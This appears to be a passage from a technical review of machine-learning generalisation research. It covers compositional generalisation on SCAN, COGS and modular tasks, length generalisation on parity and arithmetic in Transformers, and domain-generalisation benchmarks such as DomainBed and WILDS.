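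Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with *meta-learning*, in which the network trains on a long series of small tasks. In each task, it sees a few examples and must combine their parts in a new way. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that such methods take transformers past 70 per cent on the hardest versions of SCAN and COGS. This is progress, but it changes the problem, because the network now practises recombining parts in training. Some specialised methods score close to 100 per cent on these tests, but they need extra generated data or large changes to the architecture, and nobody has shown that those changes work at scale elsewhere.

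In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the correct outputs, then added reinforcement learning, in which the model samples eight answers and receives a reward for each exact match. The table shows the percentage of test items answered correctly.

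| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Except on longer outputs, these scores are far above those of the first COGS transformers, which were trained only on COGS. The newer models were pretrained on a great deal of other text. We can't tell from the scores whether that text taught them to combine parts or already contained similar combinations, and perhaps the tests themselves, which have been public for years.

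The rewards mostly changed which answer the model ranked first. On the third CFQ split, the imitation-trained Llama scored 77.9 per cent with one attempt, and at least one of its ten attempts was right 83.3 per cent of the time. A version trained with a more detailed reward scored 83.4 per cent with one attempt and 83.6 with ten. So the imitation-trained model could often produce the right answer but ranked it too low. Its mistakes also contained more of the three-word fragments that were common in the training outputs.

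### What a kernel model can do with familiar parts

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analysed *kernel models* to find out why networks fail on some new combinations and not others. A kernel model adds up a new input's similarities to all the training inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Very wide networks with random inner weights satisfy this assumption if their inputs do, so the theory covers the random-features models that are biased towards low-degree rules on bits.

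Their main theorem has a short proof. If two inputs share m components, we can always write their similarity as

K(m) = c₀ + c₁ · m + c₂ · m(m − 1)/2 + …

Here m counts the single components that they share, m(m − 1)/2 counts the shared pairs, and so on. The model's prediction is therefore a sum with one term for each component of the new input, one for each pair of components, and so on. If a pair never occurred in training, no training input shares it, so its term is zero. With two components a and b, this gives

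f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b), where f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every unseen pair.

The pair term lets the model fit any training table, but its predictions for unseen cells are always additive. This restriction follows from how the model measures similarity, and the designer did not impose it.

The theorem determines which tasks a kernel model can solve on unseen combinations. Adding two hidden values is possible because the task is additive. Ranking is also possible. A model that learns that A beats B and B beats C can infer that A beats C, because the difference between two ranks is additive.

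Sorting items into equivalent groups looks similar but is impossible. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to output a positive number for two items from the same group and a negative number otherwise. If the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all unseen, additivity forces

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

The left side should be positive and the right side negative. More training examples of other pairs cannot help, even if they logically determine all four answers.

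With three components, the model can also use pairs it has seen. Suppose a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. The model can in principle handle a new pair of features if each feature has already occurred with each context, because it can add a term for the context and first feature to a term for the context and second feature. If a test input combines a context with a feature value that never occurred with it in training, the model lacks the term it needs.

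### Two ways to fail on a solvable task

A kernel model can get a task wrong even when it can represent the right solution. Gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest weights, which usually spreads the answer over all the available terms, including the pair term. The pair term's contribution is missing on unseen pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the *memorization leak*.

They calculated its size for the addition of two values. Suppose training includes every pair in which at least one component has one of p chosen values, and both these values and the full set of values average zero. On unseen pairs, the model then predicts m · (v₁ + v₂), where

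m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

S is the share of the model's representation devoted to each single component, and the remaining 1 − 2S is devoted to the pair. If S = 0.4 and training contains only pairs with a zero in them, then p = 1 and m = 2/3, so the model's answer for 3 + 4 is about 4.7. The additive rule gives exactly 7 from the training values f(3, 0) = 3, f(0, 4) = 4 and f(0, 0) = 0. With p = 4, the model's answer rises to 6.2. The shortfall disappears only if S = ½, when the representation contains nothing about pairs. In very deep random ReLU networks, almost all of the representation is devoted to the full combination, and the model becomes a look-up table.

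The other failure, *shortcut bias*, appears in the context task. Each feature has six possible values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out all nine feature pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The rule "answer 1 in the first context and 2 in the second" is then right on two thirds of the training data but always wrong on the withheld inputs. Some kernel models relied on this rule, memorised the exceptions, and scored 0 per cent on the withheld inputs. Others, with representations that gave more weight to pairs, scored 100 per cent. When training left out only four of the nine pairs, the rule was right on 9/16 of the training data, and far more models succeeded.

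Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs. On the addition task, the networks' predictions for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The factor was closer to 1 with more training rows and columns, and when the two digits were further apart. Greater distance makes a convolutional network less likely to encode the digits as a pair. On the context task, the networks did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest one. The theory correctly predicted the direction of most effects, but it gives no numerical bounds for these networks, and its restrictions may not apply to networks that change their features a great deal.

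### More pictures or more combinations?

If failures depend on which combinations are in the training data, adding more examples of the same combinations should help little. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of adding examples from the effect of adding combinations. They used pictures with two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. Every value appeared in exactly k training combinations, and a ResNet-50 had to identify the values of both attributes in pictures of the other combinations.

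With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones even after a fourfold increase in the number of pictures, in some datasets up to 120,000. When k = 1, each colour occurs with only one shape, as in the diagonal grid from the discussion of additive functions, so more pictures of the same combinations cannot determine the others.

The results for k = 2 are more informative because the six training cells then connect all rows and columns of the three-by-three grid, which is enough to fully determine an additive rule. The networks still did much worse on the three unseen combinations, and accuracy in naming digits fell by about 78 points. Accuracy usually fell much less for one attribute than for the other. The data contained enough information for a learner with the right bias, but networks trained in the ordinary way did not use it.

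Raising n or k helped. Uselis and colleagues describe three stages as the share of combinations in training grows:

- Below about 10 per cent, the networks relied on misleading features and guessed on new combinations.
- Between 25 and 75 per cent, a classifier trained on all combinations could read both attributes from the network's features, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80 per cent.
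- Above 75 per cent, the features became close to a sum of one vector per attribute value, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets.

They also proved that once the features have this additive form, two combinations per value can be enough to classify all the rest. Getting the network to form such features took far more data. For comparison, 19 well-chosen cells determine an additive function on a ten-by-ten grid. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its performance on the test combinations.

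Large pretrained networks already had part of this compositional structure. The tested models included CLIP and DINOv2. Given two combinations per value, the best of them identified at least one attribute in each dataset with over 90 per cent accuracy, but no model did so for every attribute. All of them beat the network trained from scratch, and all improved further when the classifier on top was trained on more varied combinations.

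### Larger networks on the same tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with artificial tasks. They created M modules, each a matrix Θₖ, and built every task from at most K of them:

f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x),

where zₖ is the strength of module k in the task and Ω is the same for all tasks. An ordinary multilayer perceptron received x and a description of the task, trained on some of the tasks, and had to perform the others.

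When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, large networks explained 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the outputs of withheld tasks. This held for six kinds of task description, such as a sentence naming the modules or a few worked examples. Given enough training tasks, larger networks did better on the withheld tasks, even though they could have memorised more. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

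Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation based on network size. A network that memorises each task needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with K. They prove that, for a given accuracy, there is a network that combines the modules correctly with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. As the number of tasks grows, this solution needs far fewer neurons than memorisation. They do not prove that gradient descent finds it.

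The choice of training tasks still mattered. Networks failed when a module was missing from training, and when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. In the second case, different targets can provably agree on all the training tasks, just as they can when the rows and columns of a grid fall into separate groups. Performance also dropped when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

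In networks that succeeded, a linear function of the hidden activities could identify the task's modules. Networks that failed had often lost this information in their deeper layers, even when they received the list of modules directly as input. Four image generators showed a similar but looser pattern when given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes. How well a linear decoder could identify the requested parts accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success across types of prompt.

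Earlier results for language models were less encouraging. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which models turned sentences into formal queries. Larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, or did worse. When models received examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. These models are several generations old, and their designers did not control which combinations appeared in the pretraining data.

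### New behaviour and new code

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, controlled this completely for transformers that write small programs. Each program is a formula in one variable, with up to six operators chosen from basic arithmetic and functions such as sine and logarithm. They generated about 7 million of these programs. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced all of them.

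They placed every program on two maps, one that groups programs by the shape of their graphs and one that groups them by the structure of their code. For each map, they trained a transformer on programs from the inner 80 per cent and tested it on other programs from the same region and on programs from the outer 20 per cent. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| What is new in the outer region | Attempts | Inner region | Outer region |
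|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Code structure | 1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Code structure | 10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

The number of successes fell by almost a third when the code structure was unseen, but did not fall when the behaviour was unseen, presumably because familiar pieces of code can produce unseen behaviour. Some of the drop may be due to difficulty rather than novelty, since programs in the outer region may also be longer or more irregular.

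More computing power raised all the scores, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation by the same factor. The gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar code structures widened. The choice of training programs also mattered. A transformer trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19 per cent of problems on three test distributions. One trained on programs chosen only to cover behaviours evenly solved 30.5 per cent of problems drawn the same way, but about 10 per cent of the others.

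These were small transformers with two to eight layers, and they wrote each program without intermediate reasoning. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about current coding models, which reason at length and test their own programs.

### Learning reusable steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can apply one familiar step at a time. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* tests whether language models learn such steps separately. Its tasks use nested string functions such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)). The researchers first trained a model to imitate worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning and based the reward only on the final string. In one experiment, they did not introduce four of the 24 functions until the reinforcement learning stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nests of two and three functions.

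| Training | Seen, 2 | Seen, 3 | Unseen, 2 | Unseen, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all functions | 91 | 83 | 30 | 22 |
| The same, then rewards | 99 | 98 | 67 | 55 |
| Imitation, four functions left out | 90 | 84 | 24 | 15 |
| The same, then rewards | 99 | 96 | 52 | 36 |

A model trained only by imitation scored well on combinations it had seen and poorly on new ones. The paper attributes this to the worked solutions showing the same steps together, which lets the model fit the solutions without learning where one step ends and the next begins. During reinforcement learning, the model tries variations and earns more reward for those whose steps work on their own.

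The model needs experience of how one function's output feeds into the next, which practising the functions singly does not provide. After imitation on nests of three functions, it solved 4.8 per cent of unseen nests of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning on nests of three raised it to 42.6 per cent. The researchers also removed eight functions from the reinforcement stage. Restoring them in isolation did little for performance on deeper nests, but restoring them inside combinations recovered most of what was lost.

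Performance on unseen combinations improved most when the two stages used entirely different combinations. This may be partly because the model could also see more combinations in total that way. The theory also requires that the model already takes the useful step occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. This requirement fits Fu and Liu's finding that rewards moved right answers up the ranking but hardly increased the share of problems the model could solve in ten attempts.

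### Unfamiliar instructions and composed tasks

A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) models this as choosing among tasks known from pretraining. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the tasks that fit it. An instruction that never accompanied the right task in pretraining may lower that task's odds.

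If an odd instruction favours a wrong task by a factor of 1,000 and each example favours the right task by a factor of 2, ten examples are enough to outweigh the instruction. But if each example also carries a misleading label that favours the wrong task by a factor of 3, adding examples makes the wrong task more likely. Tong and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. They have to assume how the model treats the unfamiliar instruction, because the model's pretraining data do not determine that.

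One experiment tested Qwen3-235B, a large language model, on three-digit additions written with the wrong operator sign. When every example used × in place of +, the model's probabilities for the correct digits stabilised as the number of examples grew. When the sign varied at random between ×, / and −, the probabilities still fluctuated with close to 50 examples. Nobody knows how often such notation occurred in pretraining, so the experiment compares consistent with inconsistent notation, not strictly seen with unseen notation.

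If the task has zero probability under pretraining, no number of examples can select it in this model. A plan that divides the task into known steps avoids this problem. The error bound for the whole task is the sum of the bounds for the steps, so ten steps with an error of at most 1 per cent each give at most 10 per cent. One test used a small Llama model on seven-digit addition. A plan made of operations the model had been trained on ran more steadily than one that included seven-digit additions as steps, and the second plan did worse than answering directly. The researchers supplied both plans, so part of the compositional structure came from the researchers and not from the model.

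### Does scale supply the structure or fill the gaps?

These results could mean that large networks trained on enough varied data learn to represent parts separately and combine them by a general rule. They could also mean that scale mainly adds training examples until most test inputs are close to one, and the network interpolates between nearby examples. Scores would rise with scale in either case, so rising scores alone are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

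Enlarging a network while keeping its training combinations fixed distinguishes learning compositional structure from filling gaps between those combinations, because the unseen region stays the same size. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks performed better on withheld tasks in this setting. They also found that the share of all tasks needed for training fell as the number of possible tasks grew. If networks only filled gaps, we would expect that share to stay roughly constant.

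The picture experiments fit the second reading better, because the networks needed most of the grid before they handled the rest reliably. But the additive features that emerged at that point are what the first reading predicts. Voigt and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar kinds of programs, the transformers tended to solve those closest to a training program, which supports interpolation. They suggest that commercial models' high scores on coding tests often have the same cause. This is a conjecture, because their own transformers were tiny and nobody outside the companies can measure how far a test is from a commercial model's training data.

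Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, argues that for some structures no amount of scale is enough. On a standard but unproved assumption, transformers cannot learn to evaluate arbitrarily deeply nested "and", "or" and "not" statements at every length, even with written reasoning. The argument depends on unlimited depth and a particular model of learning, so it doesn't rule out success at any fixed depth that people use. Wei also cites scores on SLOG, an extension of COGS with new sentence structures, where transformers reached 40.6 per cent and systems with built-in grammatical knowledge reached 70.8 per cent. The second group did not have to learn how meanings combine, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of being given the rule. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*,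 treat it as a hypothesis that explicit rules help with unfamiliar combinations, and say the benefit depends on whether the rules still hold in the new setting.

I find the first reading better supported where training combinations are varied and connected, and the second where they are not.

A training set of everyday pictures cannot include every combination of objects and attributes. Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most pairs never do, even when the words are common. Combinations such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. Each further attribute multiplies the number of combinations, so a model that handles most of them must rely on some rule for combining the parts.

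## Why do models trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones?

Every training set has a longest input, but a rule such as addition applies at any length. Longer inputs fall outside the training domain, and researchers call success on them *length generalisation*. If a model trains on numbers of up to 20 digits, a problem with 21-digit numbers contains only familiar digits, but the model has never had to add digits in the 21st place.

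A second version of the problem fixes the number of positions and limits how many are active. An example is the *parity* of k bits, which is their product when we write each bit as +1 or −1. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so only the −1s are active, and a string with few of them behaves like a short input.

### Parity with too few −1s

Suppose the training data contain every string of ±1 bits in which at most r bits are −1. Abbe and colleagues proved that exactly one polynomial of degree r or less matches the target on all these strings. Among any r + 1 bits at least one is +1, so the product of their terms (xᵢ − 1) is zero on every training string. This lets us replace any product of r + 1 bits with terms of lower degree. The polynomial is unique because polynomials of degree up to r have as many coefficients as there are training strings.

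For the parity of k bits, with k above r, let s be the number of −1s among them and C(s, i) the number of ways to choose i items from s. The polynomial is

1 − 2s + 4 · C(s, 2) − … + (−2)ʳ · C(s, r).

If s is at most r, this is the complete binomial expansion of (1 − 2)ˢ, which is the parity. If s is larger, the expansion is missing its later terms. With r = 1, for instance, the polynomial is 1 − 2s, which is correct for s = 0 and s = 1 but gives −3 for s = 2, where the parity is +1.

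This polynomial is the minimum-degree interpolator, the function that fits the data with the least reliance on products of many bits. Its constant term has size C(k − 1, r), so its mean squared error over all strings exceeds C(k − 1, r)². For k = 15 and r = 6, this lower bound is 3,003², or about 9 million. The other coefficients raise the error to about 75 million. A model that always output 0 would have an error of 1. The correct output for strings with seven or fifteen −1s is −1, but the polynomial gives 127 for seven and 242,815 for fifteen.

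Abbe and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron on the product of 15 bits, with the number of −1s in each training input capped at values from 6 to 10, and then uncapped. The lower the cap, the less weight the network put on the full product and the more it put on low-degree terms. The theorem predicts the direction of this shift, but it predicts enormous errors only for a learner that follows the low-degree preference exactly, and multilayer perceptrons follow it loosely.

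### Dimensions that training never reaches

Chen and colleagues describe an input of size n as a point in an n-dimensional space of hidden variables. When the task is adding two numbers, each variable is the pair of digits in one place. Small problems fill a low-dimensional part of the space, and larger ones extend into dimensions the training data contain no information about. We can't learn from adding three-digit numbers what a fourth digit contributes, unless we already know that every place works the same way.

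They prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this case, similar to Wolpert's, and conclude that a learner needs a bias suited to the task. The theorem applies only when the training data contains no large problems. Adding a few five-digit sums to the three-digit ones can force a model to process the later digits.

Chen and colleagues also separate the size of a problem from the length of its text. "1 + 1234" is shorter than "123 + 123", but it involves four digit places instead of three. A model may fail on larger problems because it learned the wrong rule, or because it cannot find the right digits in an unfamiliar layout.

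### Early failures of Transformers

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on parity with strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. They also used short programs that set variables to true or false, with 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing. Accuracy was near perfect at the training lengths and fell quickly beyond them. A model with 64 billion parameters failed in the same way as one with 244 million.

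In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues inferred that the models counted all the ones at once and learned which counts were odd, instead of updating the parity after each bit. If so, learning the answers for 12 and 13 ones would not help a model with 25.

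Networks with the same architecture, data and training loss differed widely in how well they handled longer inputs, depending on settings such as the learning rate, so choosing the best-trained model didn't solve the problem.

### Short programs that work at every length

Transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) tries to predict which ones using RASP, a programming language in which a single Transformer layer can carry out each basic line. The paper's restricted version, RASP-L, is meant to contain only programs that are easy to learn. It has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its programs can compare two positions or move to the next one, but they cannot calculate with positions, for example to find the middle of the input.

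They conjectured that a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One Transformer can solve the task at all lengths.
- The solution has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out every shorter program that fails on long inputs.

Copying a string without repeated symbols meets these conditions. At each step, the model finds the last symbol it wrote in the original string and outputs the one that follows it there. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two different symbols, each occurs many times, so the model has to calculate positions instead. Models failed to do this on strings longer than those in training. For addition and parity in their usual formats, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than the training maximum.

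Program length and polynomial degree can predict different behaviour on unseen inputs. Zhou and colleagues trained a Transformer to output 1 only if all of 20 bits were 1, with the last five bits always 1 in training. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data ignores those five bits, but the shortest program checks all 20 for a 0. The Transformer behaved like the program, with 100 per cent accuracy on the unseen cases. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case because every bit matters to the target, as in their own example of a product of four bits with no irrelevant bits.

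Nobody can check the conjecture's third condition in advance, because finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) adds that large, randomly initialised Transformers may mix many computations together, so a short program isn't necessarily easy for them to learn.

### From conjecture to theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks a Transformer with nearly the lowest complexity among those that are exactly right on inputs up to length n/2. Complexity is measured by the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. For targets in a certain class, the chosen Transformer is also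 right on inputs up to length n once n is large enough. This works because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, and training eventually covers all those lengths.

The class includes every task that can be written as a program in C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions with some property and then add, subtract or compare the counts. These programs can use information about position only through repeating patterns or fixed short distances. C-RASP can express majority voting and checking that brackets balance but not parity, because its programs can compare counts but cannot test whether an arbitrarily large count is odd.

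Copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers are outside the class. Huang and colleagues proved that, for tasks in the class, the first half of an input can pass to the second half only an amount of information proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but copying requires passing on the whole string.

They tested the theory on Transformers trained on inputs up to length 50. For 17 simple formal languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The Transformers generalised to lengths 101 to 150 on the 13 languages and failed on the four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory's predictions. They chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so the successes show that suitable settings exist but don't show that someone with only short data would find them.

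The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the program's size, even for C-RASP programs with only two levels of counting. For Transformers with fixed numerical precision, a length exponential in the program's size is enough, and some programs need that much.

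Long examples can also replace many short ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026), a random string may have to pass through up to C stages before it reveals a difference between two Transformers. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 10, the bound guarantees that at least 1 in 1,024 strings of ten letters will pass through all the stages, compared with at least 59 per cent of strings of twenty letters. Doubling the training length therefore reduces the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of about 600.

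### Finding the right place

A Transformer gets the order of its inputs from a *position encoding*. An absolute encoding gives each position its own learned vector, while a relative encoding represents the distance between two positions. Chen and colleagues compared them in a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on position. With the absolute encoding, training leaves the weights at zero for positions beyond the training length. The relative encoding makes all pairs of positions at the same distance share a weight, so the layer generalises if the target uses only distances that occur in training.

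Copying doesn't meet this condition. In "abc=abc", each letter of the copy comes four places after its original, and this distance grows with the string's length. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an encoding that compares how far each letter is from a marker, such as the start of the text or the equals sign. After training on up to five letters, a Transformer with this encoding could copy up to ten, while one with the ordinary relative encoding could not. The new encoding also extended addition from four digits to five with nearly perfect accuracy.

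Changing the text can serve the same purpose. Zhou and colleagues put matching labels on the digits to be added, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. They also had the model write the last digit of the answer first, which lets it work out each carry from the digit it has just written. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most runs were perfect once training included numbers of more than 40 digits. When the model wrote the answer in the usual order, the labels alone did not make it generalise to these sums, but adding more training examples with long carries did.

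### Writing down the steps

Written intermediate steps turn one long calculation into many short ones. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled the bits and had the model write the running parity after each 1, so each step needed only the previous result and the next 1. Some runs trained on up to 30 bits were perfectly accurate at 50 bits, as were all runs trained on up to 40. But steps that look natural to people can lower accuracy, as they did when the task was to find the most common symbol in a string and the written steps had no short RASP-L program.

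Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on written steps did not prevent it from failing on longer inputs. On long strings, the model made mistakes even in the early steps, which it had practised on shorter strings, so it was probably attending to the wrong part of the input. Putting a few short worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, worked better. A pretrained model with 128 billion parameters could then track a coin through as many as 20 flips, and its accuracy declined much more slowly as the inputs got longer.

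### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that labels, position encodings and written steps have typically let Transformers do arithmetic on inputs two or three times the training length, with high but not perfect accuracy. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained models to compute parity with written steps on 10 to 40 bits, then tested them on up to 200. Results were much worse with standard position encodings than with the paper's special one. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that a Transformer trained only on short additions failed on longer ones, but often succeeded when it was also trained on a related task at the greater length.

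Other systems have extrapolated much further by learning a small step and repeating it as often as the input requires. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and LSTM networks, which read one symbol at a time, to write out their steps and call an external tool repeatedly. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) used a neural cellular automaton, which applies the same learned rule to update each cell from its neighbours. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained a small controller on the individual steps of an expert procedure.

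| System | Task | Training, up to | Test, up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba and LSTM with a tool | Addition | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | Perfect in the best run |
| Cellular automaton | Multiplication | 6 bits | 4,096 bits | 100 per cent correct |
| Learned controller | Addition | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | Several runs succeeded |
| Learned controller | Multiplication | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | Several runs succeeded |

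Longer inputs require these systems to take more steps of the same kinds. The tool-using networks and the controllers also received demonstrations of the steps, which supply much of the structure that a Transformer trained only on questions and answers has to discover. Without the tool, the Mamba and LSTM networks generalised little or not at all.

Applying the same layers several times, as *looped* Transformers do, does not by itself ensure that a model works on longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) improved results on addition, parity and copying by matching the number of repetitions to the size of the problem. But the looped models in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) predicted every digit correctly for sums of one to eight digits and became less accurate on longer ones.

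The step a model repeats must also be correct, and short examples may not be enough to identify the correct step. *Differentiable Exact Learning* shows this by constructing spurious controllers for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce the expert's short demonstrations.

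## What do benchmarks show about real distribution shifts?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers chose what to withhold, such as one orientation of a digit or every string above a certain length. A model in use may instead receive photographs from a new camera or images of tissue samples from a new hospital, and nobody knows in advance how these differ from its training data. Benchmarks of *domain generalisation* imitate this situation with data from several environments. Researchers train a model on some of the environments and test it on another.

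### Tuned ERM against specialised methods

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for this problem, each tested with its own datasets, networks and settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms under identical conditions. These included ERM, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and several methods that make features look alike across environments. Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven image datasets, including PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

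For each test environment, they trained on the remaining environments and tried 20 random settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and compared three ways of choosing the final settings. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the seven datasets.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
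| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| One whole training environment at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Held-out examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed these gains mainly to a larger network, varied distortions of the training pictures and careful tuning, and they noted that some of the older methods might improve with the same changes.

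The choice of settings mattered most for the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label well in some environments and badly in others. When settings were chosen on the training environments, ERM scored 52.0 per cent and IRM 51.8. When they were chosen on the test environment, the scores rose to 58.5 and 70.2. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original experiment, a network given no colour information was about 14 points less accurate in the training environments than one that used colour. Choosing settings by validation accuracy in those environments therefore favours an IRM penalty too weak to work. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation for the low scores of many methods in DomainBed.

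Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not accept those scores as a valid benchmark, because someone without labels from the test environment can't choose settings on it. They argued that choosing settings, like fitting the model, requires an assumption about how test data relate to training data, and that a method without a rule for choosing settings is incomplete. Even when settings were chosen on the test environment, IRM had an advantage only on the coloured digits. Its average on the other six datasets was 1.8 points below ERM's.

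### Accuracy on the line

DomainBed's datasets were partly artificial. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected shifts that arise in applications. Three of their datasets became standard tests:

- **iWildCam** asks for the animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The test cameras are new, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.
- **FMoW** asks what a satellite picture shows. The training pictures date from 2002 to 2013 and the test pictures from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
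- **Camelyon17** asks whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The test patches come from a hospital with different staining and imaging.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for a relation between accuracy on such shifts and accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. They stretched both axes near 0 and 100 per cent, where differences between models are otherwise hard to see.

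When each model's accuracy under the shift was plotted against its accuracy on the original distribution, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation between models on a newly collected test set for ImageNet, and 98.4 per cent on FMoW. It lay below the diagonal, so models still lost accuracy under the shift, but the loss was predictable. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. The classical domain-adaptation bounds only limit how far the two accuracies can differ, so they would have allowed much more scatter.

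Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with an ordinary accuracy of 95 per cent scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strongly distorting the training pictures reduced it. The relation between the two accuracies was also weak when the researchers added random noise to small photographs. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, and networks trained from scratch followed a different line with much more scatter.

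### When the line slopes downwards

Later work found that models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes did worse under the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this happens on real data as well as in constructed examples. They pointed out that in such cases, a study that selects models by ordinary accuracy will discard the ones that do best under the shift before testing them on it.

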